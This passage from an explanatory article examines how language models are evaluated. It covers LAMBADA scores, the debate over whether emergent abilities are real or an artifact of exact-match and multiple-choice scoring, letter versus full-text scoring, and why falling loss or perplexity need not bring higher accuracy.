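
That is close to the 86 passages out of 100 that Chu and colleagues' annotator got right. With one reader and so few passages, true human accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower, but 95% would be surprising. On this evidence, few-shot GPT-3 was already about as accurate as a person. Rae and colleagues listed human expert scores for many of their tasks, but not for LAMBADA.

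LAMBADA contains only words that people can guess from a long context, so even a better estimate of human performance on it would not show much about how well people predict ordinary text. Shlegeris and colleagues also make this argument, and their participants did far worse than GPT-3 on web text.

Zero-shot scores did level off for a while, as Bisk and colleagues had predicted. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports 76.6% for the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG, only 0.4 points more than GPT-3, which is a third of its size. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, reached 77.4% with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it scored 2.9 points higher. This again suggests that the amount of training text, and not only model size, was limiting scores.

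Part of the plateau comes from the test itself, because some passages can continue in several acceptable ways. The few-shot test includes solved fill-in-the-blank examples, which rule out many of these continuations. Its highest possible accuracy is therefore higher than the zero-shot test's, and its lowest possible perplexity is lower, although both use the same passages.

LAMBADA scores from the lm-evaluation-harness and DeepEval can't be compared directly. The harness's default scores are subject to the lower ceiling, while DeepEval's solved examples give a model at least some of the missing information.

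## Multi-step tasks and the dispute over emergent abilities

GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy on LAMBADA rose with each increase in model size, but on some other tasks, accuracy stays near zero over a long range of sizes and then rises quickly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. Models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%, while perplexity on general text declined steadily with size. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps reflect sudden changes in the models or only the scoring method.

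### Flat accuracy and falling loss

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. They argue that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a scaling curve, performance stays close to random guessing up to a certain model size, then rises well above chance.

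Accuracy that stays flat as models grow can mislead people about what further scaling will do. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, when given one solved example. OpenAI suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes OpenAI had proposed.

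Wei and colleagues knew that the choice of score might explain some of these jumps. In an appendix, they looked at six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Google's LaMDA models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to chance on all six. If cross-entropy loss on the correct answers was falling across these models, they were improving in a way that accuracy didn't register, whereas flat loss would mean they weren't improving at all.

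All six tasks had the second outcome. Three of them require a written answer: modified arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and unscrambling words. Loss on these three fell while the error rate stayed near 100%. The loss curve also had an "elbow", where improvement sped up, at about the model size where the error rate began to drop. The elbow suggests that the scoring wasn't the only cause of these jumps.

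On the other three tasks, where the model chooses from a list, loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one. Even though the probabilities add up to 1, this can happen when a model becomes less overconfident. Suppose a model guesses at random between two options and always gives its guess a probability of 0.99. The correct option gets 0.99 on half the questions and 0.01 on the rest, for an average loss of 2.31 nats, and so does the wrong option. If the model lowers its confidence to 0.51, both losses fall to 0.69, but it is still guessing. So falling loss on the correct option doesn't prove that a model is getting closer to solving a multiple-choice task. In the LaMDA results, the probabilities of right and wrong options eventually separated, at the model sizes where accuracy rose.

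### The arithmetic of exact match

Many of the tasks with sudden jumps require an answer of several tokens and give credit only if every token is right, a rule called exact match. If an answer has k tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^k.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, k = 1 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
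| Exact match, k = 5 | 3.1% | 32.8% | 77.4% |
| Exact match, k = 10 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 59.9% |
| Average number of wrong tokens, k = 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five expected errors but raises exact match by only about 11 points. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase half as large, adds 49 points. One more percentage point of per-token accuracy adds 0.02 points of exact match at p = 0.5 and 6.6 points at p = 0.95. Exact match rises smoothly with p, with no critical value at which the ability switches on, although the curve can look as if there were one.

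The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, but real errors tend to cluster because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and gets each token right with probability 0.6 on the other half. Its average per-token accuracy is 80%, but its exact match on ten-token answers is about 50%, whereas the formula predicts 10.7%. Such clustering makes the rise in exact match less steep than p^k suggests.

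Each LAMBADA answer is a single word of one or a few tokens, so this effect is small there. The zero scores of 2016 had a different cause, since the passages had been chosen to be hard for the language models of the time.

### The case that emergence is a mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned this arithmetic into a general explanation. They start from the premise that models improve smoothly on each token. For illustration, they let the loss per token fall as a power law in the number of parameters. If a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, its chance of picking the right one is e^(−loss), so:

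exact match ≈ e^(−k × loss)

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" acknowledges in a footnote that the assumption that tokens are independent is false, but says the approximation still resembles the published curves. Accuracy is less closely tied to loss under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.51 gets every answer right, although multiplying those probabilities predicts 0.1% accuracy on ten-token answers.

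The next premise is that the tester uses a score that distorts this smooth improvement. Exact match is nonlinear, because a fixed gain in per-token accuracy raises the score far more when that accuracy is already high. Multiple-choice accuracy is discontinuous, because the score on a question jumps from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes more probable than the others.

Small test sets can also hide gradual improvement. A model with an exact match of 0.1% has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, the same score as a model with no ability. On average, it would need about 10,000 questions to get ten right. Schaeffer and colleagues add that developers train few large models, which leaves wide gaps in the scaling curve. The GPT-3 models the researchers could test included none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

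The three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% fit this account fairly well. If the formula holds and loss follows a power law, then minus the logarithm of accuracy follows the same power law, whatever the number of tokens. This value is 4.61 for the model with 6 billion parameters and 2.53 for the one with 13 billion. Continuing that decline to 175 billion gives 0.34, or an accuracy of 72%. Extrapolating accuracy itself, by adding the same number of percentage points for each doubling of size, would give only 32%. The 72% forecast is fragile because it depends on two scores, and the lower one is a rounded 1%. A true score of 0.5% would raise the forecast to 81%, and 1.5% would lower it to 63%. The forecast was also made in hindsight. But it shows that whether an ability counts as unpredictable can depend on which curve one extrapolates.

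### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved gradually. When the researchers generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model was more accurate than chance. Accuracy also fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit in the answer, as p^k predicts.

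Because only published BIG-Bench results were available for most models, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" counted where the jumps occurred. It scored emergence as the difference between the best and worst results in a model family, divided by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred measures showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

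That percentage would be more informative if we knew how many of all BIG-Bench results use those two measures, since a measure that is used more often will also show more jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in part that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the other scores don't show the jump. Berti and colleagues object that the count treats a result as emergent only if its emergence score is above 100, and they suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might qualify too. Their example is a family of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Its emergence score is only 8.5, so it would fail even their looser test, despite a jump of 70 percentage points. The emergence score is therefore a poor guide to how rare jumps are, at least when there are only a few model sizes.

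Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where researchers had not reported emergent abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, and found that the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead measured the share of pictures whose error was below a suitable cutoff, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when success required getting several characters in a row right, as did a family of small networks that read handwritten digits. These experiments prove that a score can create the appearance of emergence, but not that this happened in any particular language model.

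### Partial credit

Wei and colleagues had already tried giving partial credit. They took three BIG-Bench tasks that ask for written answers and rescored them with every measure the benchmark offered, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count words and phrases shared with a reference answer. The jumps remained, so they concluded that exact-match scoring did not fully explain them.

Schaeffer and colleagues respond that BLEU and ROUGE aren't smooth either. BLEU takes a geometric mean of the overlap in sequences of one to four words. A three-word answer contains no four-word sequence, so it can score zero even when it matches the reference perfectly. In simulations, a slight rise in the error rate per token made both measures fall sharply. A sudden rise in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that the model's ability rose suddenly.

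Berti and colleagues point out that token edit distance can be small even when the numerical error is large. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. If each digit is a token, the answer 2,724 is one edit away from correct, although it is wrong by 7,000. The answer 9,699 is wrong by only 25 but needs three edits. A falling edit distance shows that more of the digits are right, but not necessarily that the model is getting better at addition.

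Berti and colleagues also criticize a graph in which Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale. An increase from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest on such a scale, but most people would call it a large jump. Both scales are reasonable for different purposes. If exact match is e^(−k × loss), its logarithm is the natural quantity to check against the theory, which implies steady progress. Someone who wants to use a model for bookkeeping cares about the ordinary scale, because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. Similarly, a computer program with one wrong token may not run. For such users, the rapid rise in exact match changes what they can use the model for, even if each token improved gradually.

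Berti and colleagues add that the GPT-3 curves are somewhat irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only a "qualitative" match with their formula, without a statistical test. The match therefore supports the formula as a rough explanation but doesn't rule out real jumps as well.

### Thresholds in pre-training loss

Exact-match scoring of long answers can't explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) studied both kinds of task in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested copies saved during training. They plotted scores against pre-training loss, the loss on the general text used for training, rather than against model size.

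Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores. On eight of twelve datasets, accuracy improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of 9, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Since loss depends on training text as well as size, a small model can cross this threshold if it is trained on enough text. Du and colleagues cite LLaMA-13B, which beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU with less computing power. They therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

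They then repeated the exam tests with two continuous scores. One was the probability of the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used on LaMDA. For N questions with C options each, it is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ_i Σ_j (y_ij − q_ij)²

Here q_ij is the model's probability for option j of question i, and y_ij is 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. The probability of the correct option stayed at chance until loss fell to about the same threshold, then began to rise.

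Du and colleagues show that the Brier score can improve without any learning about the questions, so its improvement before the threshold does not by itself support the mirage argument. Suppose the correct answers are spread evenly over four options. A model that always answers A with complete confidence has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither uses the question, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability. In the experiments, the score did not fall below 0.75 until the threshold.

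This affects one of the main results of Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that LaMDA's jumps on several BIG-Bench tasks disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculated what guessing would score on four of these tasks and concluded that only the largest LaMDA model did better. If they are right, the smooth curve for the smaller models mostly reflects a decline in misplaced confidence. However, Du and colleagues had to assume that the published scores had been divided by the number of answer options.

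Their own evidence also has a gap, because they used continuous scores only on MMLU and C-Eval. GSM8K requires several steps of reasoning and gives credit only for the right final answer, so exact-match scoring could still explain the threshold there. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer, so another developer couldn't use it to predict when a new model will start to pass exams.

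### Repeated training runs

Most scaling curves have only one model at each size, so part of a jump in accuracy could be luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, checked this by training small Transformers many times with different random seeds, which determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one task, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits had to add 40-digit numbers. The researchers did 200 runs at each size, and at many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of successes and one of failures.

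As models grew, the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of the successful runs. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on the random seeds. The cluster of successful runs also appeared abruptly. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers, but some succeeded at three, well below the size at which most runs did.

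The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which varies continuously, so they didn't depend on exact-match scoring. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. The researchers reset its last layers at random 80 times, each time retraining it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture came from MMLU, some runs scored near 0% because they hadn't learned to answer with a valid letter, while others scored 25% or more. Loss on the MMLU answers also formed clusters, but loss on the training text did not, so general loss didn't show that the runs had split into two groups. With the same mixture, a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above chance every time. Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so these experiments used toy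 networks and partly reset models, and it is uncertain how much luck contributed to the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed individual models through training. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, and studied five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model reads a sequence of numbers, then most of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next number.

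The answer is a single token, and the researchers tracked its probability, so neither exact-match scoring nor a cutoff could create a jump. The probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a 143,000-step run. The rise came at different times for different random seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned the task.

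Baherwani and colleagues also identified a likely cause. In a Transformer, components called attention heads control how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. At the time of the jump, some heads had begun to focus on the tokens needed for copying. The researchers took these attention patterns from the model saved just after the jump and imposed them on the model saved just before it. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. This is stronger evidence of a real internal change than any scaling curve, although the models were small and the main tests used one prompt at a time.

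Jumps like these are compatible with smooth perplexity. If a model learns thousands of small patterns at different times, the average loss over a large body of text can fall steadily while each pattern appears abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues say a similar hypothesis is worth studying. Averaging over many different models may also hide jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition, but this result describes the average model, so a particular model family could still have a jump.

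### What both sides accept

The two original papers have more in common than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues reported that loss improves while accuracy is flat, and warned that exact match can make gradual progress look like emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but wrote that their paper should not be taken to mean that language models cannot have such abilities.

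Later evidence supports this middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all, because sharp transitions also occur in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs. It is still unclear which jumps in behavior reflect a change in a model's internal workings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists when the measure, prompt or test items change, and looking for a mechanism that explains it. Few of the published examples have passed all of these checks. Berti and colleagues note that researchers have not yet looked for such a mechanism behind most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue.

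The remaining disagreement is partly about what "unpredictable" means. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics, Wei's first reason for caring about emergence is that it is hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that forecasters should extrapolate a continuous score, or use enough test questions to measure low accuracies. But someone who needs whole answers to be correct has to convert the forecast score into accuracy, and the conversion magnifies errors. If a forecaster expects a per-token accuracy of 95%, give or take two points, on ten-token answers, the formula p^k gives an exact-match accuracy anywhere from 48% to 74%.

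## Multiple-choice exams: better loss without better answers

A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so a model doesn't have to get every token of a long answer right, as exact-match scoring requires. Loss and accuracy can still diverge because a wrong option can gain probability faster than the correct one. In one set of models, loss on mathematics questions fell by 31% as size increased 240-fold, while accuracy stayed at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

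### Letters and full answers

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) compares two common ways to turn a model's probabilities into an answer. In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model's answer is the letter with the highest probability. In full-text scoring, also called cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question. The tester adds each option to the question separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them.

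Full-text scoring favors short options, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests, compare four ways of scoring an option a after a question q:

- no correction: ln P(a | q)
- per token: ln P(a | q) / number of tokens in a
- per character: ln P(a | q) / number of characters in a
- mutual information: ln P(a | q) − ln P(a | "Answer:")

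The last one measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so it doesn't penalize an option just for being an unusual phrase. *OLMES* gives the example of "whirlpool bath", which is much rarer than "bathtub". *Surface Form Competition* (2021) argued for this kind of correction because the probability of a correct answer is split among its different wordings, only one of which is on the list.

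The choice of correction can affect the score more than the choice of model. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions where chance is 25%, Pythia-1B scored 20.2% without a correction, 28.6% with a per-character correction, 30.4% with a per-token correction and 40.4% with mutual information. Some effects are accidental, such as the same model's rise from 56.6% to 61.1% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ with the per-character correction. The correction could change the score there only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

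Letter scoring needs no length correction, which *In Case You Missed It* (2024) treats as an advantage because the choice of correction is partly arbitrary and affects how models rank. But the model has to match its preferred answer to the right letter, and the order of the options can influence its choice. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that reordering the options or changing how the answer is selected could shift a model's rank by up to eight places.

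Even a score on a named benchmark is therefore ambiguous. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes running three versions of the MMLU test code. Analytics India Magazine reported that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 48.8% with one version and 63.7% with another.

### A right answer that turns wrong

One of the questions in ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions, asks what the Earth's core is mostly made of. Suppose that two models give the options these probabilities under full-text scoring, without a length correction:

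| Continuation | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Iron (correct) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Magma | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Basalt | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Quartz | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Any other text | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The probability of "iron" doubles, so the loss on the correct answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61 nats and perplexity falls from 10 to 5. But the probability of "magma" triples and overtakes that of "iron", so the larger model gets the question wrong. This differs from the three routes to lower perplexity described earlier, which never turn a right answer into a wrong one.

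Much of the improvement in loss comes from the larger model getting better at producing text that looks like one of the options. Among the four options alone, the share of "iron" has fallen from 50% to 42%.

With letter scoring, there are fewer ways for a correct answer to turn wrong while loss falls. If the four letters share all the probability, the top one has at least 0.25, so doubling it would give that letter at least half, and no other letter could overtake it. But if the correct letter rises only from 0.30 to 0.40 while a wrong one rises from 0.25 to 0.45, loss falls from 1.20 to 0.92 nats and the answer becomes wrong.

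A model can put much more probability on the answer options without becoming much more accurate. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) tested six models on MMLU and two other benchmarks. On MMLU, showing the models the options without the question mostly taught them what an answer looks like. It raised the total probability on the options from about 0% to 67% on average, but changed accuracy by only 6 points. Adding the question helped the models choose an answer, raising accuracy by 12 points and the total probability by only 3.

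They also varied the prompt and the number of solved examples. FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, always had higher MMLU accuracy in settings where it assigned more probability to the answer options (a rank correlation of 1.00). For OPT-30B, which was trained only to predict the next token, the correlation was −0.84.

### From log-probability to accuracy

The wrong options also make exam scores harder to predict from computing power. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, broke the calculation of accuracy into steps and checked where the relationship with computing power weakens. The two imaginary models above show what happens at each step:

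| Score on the question | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct option | −2.30 | −1.61 |
| Probability among all possible text | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability among the four options | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The first two scores improve and the last two get worse.

The researchers used twelve benchmarks and five families of open models: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and most families included copies saved during training. For every question, they calculated how strongly each score correlated with training compute across the models in each family. A correlation near 1 means that models trained with more compute almost always did better on that question.

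On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities didn't change the order of the models, so rank correlations stayed the same. Counting only the probability on the listed options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and the final conversion to right or wrong reduced it further. Across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarizing the results, the correlations weakened in the same order at least 82% of the time with one standard measure of correlation, and 86% and 90% with the other two.

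Part of the last drop is unavoidable, because a score of 0 or 1 can't follow compute closely. Suppose every model in a large family below some level of compute gets a question wrong and every model above it gets it right. Even then, the rank correlation between accuracy on that question and compute is at most 0.87, and it exceeds 0.75 only if the switch falls in the middle half of the family. The drop from 90% to 40% has a different cause, since those scores are still continuous. It comes from dividing by the probabilities of all four options, including the three wrong ones.

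A model's score on a question can depend on how it divides probability among the wrong options. If it gives the correct option 40%, it answers correctly when the other three get 20% each, but incorrectly when one of them gets all of the remaining 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of the correct and incorrect options usually rose together as compute increased. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this uncertainty about accuracy, because moving probability from one incorrect option to another may change the model's answer on some questions and not on others. To forecast accuracy, one would have to predict the probability of each incorrect option on each question.

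In the dispute over emergent abilities, some of these researchers had replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which is continuous. The same results show the limits of this remedy, because the Brier score was hardly more predictable than the probability share it is calculated from. In the example above, it worsens from 0.42 to 0.59 even though the loss on the correct answer improves. A continuous score avoids the sudden jump from 0 to 1, but it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

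### Flat mathematics scores in OPT and Pythia

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, reports a much starker divergence. He tested two older families of open models, Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 30 billion parameters, on 250 questions for each of three tasks: MMLU mathematics, multi-digit arithmetic, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

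| Task | Change in loss, OPT 125 million to 30 billion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU mathematics | −31.1% | 19.2–20.4% at every size |
| Arithmetic | −26.6% | rose from 2.4% to 31% |
| Matching questions | −16.3% | about 60% throughout |

On MMLU mathematics, loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1 nats, lowering perplexity from 22 to 8. Marín concludes that these models plateau on tasks that require knowledge, and that growing beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters helps little. Because both families show the pattern, he suspects their shared decoder-only Transformer architecture, though he leaves open whether the cause is instead how these particular models were trained.

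His contrast between knowledge and procedure is imperfect, because the exam questions come from high school mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra, where a student usually has to work something out. Unlike the arithmetic task, they are also multiple-choice, so the format could account for the different results.

### Twelve models, one answer?

The seven OPT models' accuracies range from 19.2% to 20.4%, a difference of only three questions out of 250. If the models had been guessing independently, their scores would typically have spread over about seven percentage points. The models were probably giving nearly the same answers, right and wrong, at every size.

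This would happen if the models nearly always chose the same letter. Their accuracy would then be the share of questions for which that letter is correct, regardless of how much mathematics they knew. With 250 questions, a share of 20% for one of four letters is not unusual. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) describes a clear case with 435 small models and 2,000 MMLU questions. The models' log-probabilities differed on every question, but all the accuracies were within five questions of 24.2% because the top letter never changed. Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models behaved the same way.

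Scores below chance can also come from the scoring rule. In EleutherAI's published results, one model's accuracy on MMLU's conceptual physics questions was 24.7% without a length correction and 18.7% with one. Marín doesn't specify whether he scored letters, full text or generated answers, so it's hard to tell which explanation applies.

Another experiment in Marín's paper adds to the doubt. It swaps the attention patterns of OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, whose MMLU accuracies before the swap are 50.0% and 43.8%. These figures match 8 and 7 right answers out of 16, so the samples may have been tiny. Even so, a model with a true accuracy of 20% would get 8 or more out of 16 right less than 1% of the time. The two experiments probably used different questions or scoring, but he doesn't explain the discrepancy.

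After the swap, one model's accuracy fell to zero. Random guessing among four options would still get some answers right, so the test may have counted replies that weren't valid options as wrong. If the main test did the same, invalid replies could partly explain why its scores were below 25%.

### What the loss covers

A falling loss means only that the correct text became more probable, so it doesn't establish Marín's claim that the models learn to give wrong answers with confidence. The wrong options may also have become more probable, as in the "magma" example, but he reports no probabilities for them.

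He also doesn't specify which tokens the loss covers. If it covers only the correct letter, then a model that knows no mathematics but gives each of the four letters a probability of 0.25 has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The best loss he reports, 2.1, is worse than that. It corresponds to a typical probability of about 12% for the correct letter, up from 4.5% at a loss of 3.1. The models could have improved this much without any progress in mathematics, just by learning that a letter comes next. If they divided their probability equally among the four letters, the total on all four would have risen from 18% to 49%.

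If the loss instead covers the questions, it mostly measures how well the models predict the wording of mathematics problems. Either way, the loss could fall by 31% without the models getting closer to choosing the correct option.

### Letters against full text in the same models

The best check on the ceiling is to score the same model family both ways, as Gu and colleagues did with five solved examples in every prompt. When scoring full text, they used the per-character correction on both benchmarks shown here.

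| Model | MMLU by letter | MMLU by full text | ARC-Easy by letter | ARC-Easy by full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 26.5% | 31.1% | 24.0% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-6.7B | 25.4% | 37.7% | 24.9% | 72.6% |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3% | 40.5% | 27.0% | 78.9% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 83.6% | 81.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 66.6% | 51.1% | 92.4% | 86.6% |
| Llama3-70B | 79.8% | 60.7% | 97.7% | 89.6% |

The larger Pythia model does no better than the smaller one on MMLU when scored by answer letter, but it does 6.6 points better when scored by the full text of the answer. On ARC-Easy, Pythia-6.7B picks the correct text for nearly three-quarters of the questions but does no better than chance when it has to name a letter. A flat letter score is therefore not evidence that a model has stopped learning facts.

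The ability to use letters can develop late in training. OLMo-7B-0424, a later version of OLMo-7B, stayed at chance when answering MMLU questions by letter until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its letter score then rose quickly and passed its full-text score. The Pythia models stopped at 300 billion tokens, so their poor letter scores would be unsurprising even without a ceiling. However, they were trained on different data from OLMo, and 400 billion isn't a general threshold.

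Full-text scoring also has limits, because it can't sensibly handle an option such as "none of the above" and it understates the accuracy of the strongest models. On ARC Challenge, Llama3-70B got 31% of the questions wrong when scored by full text but only 6.3% when scored by letter. Gu and colleagues therefore score each model both ways and keep the better result.

These MMLU scores are averages over all 57 subjects, so they don't show that Pythia or OPT would improve on Marín's mathematics questions under full-text scoring. The questions may have been too hard for every model he tested, which would be a limit of those models but not necessarily of their architecture.

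### Later models with the same architecture

Much smaller models have since passed the supposed ceiling. Qwen2-0.5B, a decoder-only model from 2024 with one-sixtieth of OPT-30B's parameters, scored 45.3% on MMLU in Gu and colleagues' tests. *Think Twice* (2026) compared open base models and reported MMLU scores from 43% to 77%. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the best score in its data on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 73.2% for DeepSeek V3.

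Models have also improved at mathematics. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates models' ability on a scale where higher is better. In mathematics, the chat version of Llama 2 scores −4.23 with 13 billion parameters and −3.18 with 70 billion. The 2023 version of GPT-4 scores −1.85, and Qwen3.5-397B, from 2026, scores +1.58.

Besides differing in size, newer models train on more and better text, some of it written as questions and answers. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that raising the share of instruction-style text in pretraining can improve a base model's performance, which may help explain why some recent small models can handle lettered options. *OPT-IML* (2022) trained the 30-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of OPT to follow instructions, without changing their architecture. This raised their average zero-shot accuracy by about 6–7% on 14 tasks,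 which did not include MMLU.

Marín's result is therefore a useful warning against judging OPT or Pythia by loss alone. It does not show that decoder-only models have a ceiling, and its flat scores probably reflect how the models answered more than their knowledge.

### Using the probability as the score

If accuracy can't distinguish weak models, researchers can instead score them by the probability they assign to the correct answer. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 26 models of 2 billion parameters, trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text. They looked for scores that rose steadily during training, differed clearly from chance, and ranked the models consistently from one saved copy to the next.

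The probability of the correct answer won 93% of its comparisons with other measures on these criteria, and accuracy won 6%. Full-text scoring also did much better than letter scoring. For three larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters), the gap narrowed to 63% versus 37%.

The choice of scoring setup affects which training data a developer would pick. When researchers ranked six Norwegian models under two plausible setups, the two rankings were largely reversed, and the training text that came first in one came last in the other.

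A score can rise steadily without the answers getting better, as the "iron" example shows. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a setup can meet all three criteria while measuring only a narrow ability. Probability is most useful for comparing models whose accuracy is still near chance. In the larger models, accuracy already rose more steadily with training than probability did. It came out ahead in 53% of comparisons on that criterion, and probability in 44%, though three models are too few to establish where the change occurs.

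## Models with equal perplexity and unequal accuracy

Perplexity can improve a great deal without producing more right answers, as OPT's mathematics scores illustrate. Equal corpus perplexity doesn't mathematically guarantee equal accuracy either. The invented Models D and E had almost the same perplexity but accuracies 20 points apart. In practice, models trained on the same text perform quite similarly on other tasks when their perplexities are equal, but models trained on different text often don't. A compressed copy of a model can also keep the original's accuracy while giving many different answers.

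### Six sizes of OPT

If perplexity determined ability, a small model late in its training would perform like a large model that had reached the same perplexity early on. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe et al., 2022) tested this with checkpoints of Meta's OPT models. The six models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and shared a tokenizer and a training set.

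The researchers measured perplexity on held-out text from the same mix of sources as the training data. They measured accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two solved examples in each prompt. The curves of average accuracy against perplexity largely overlapped for the different model sizes. Larger models were more accurate after the same number of training tokens, while smaller models, except the very smallest, were more accurate for the same amount of computation. Du and colleagues also found that their three model sizes scored about the same at equal loss.

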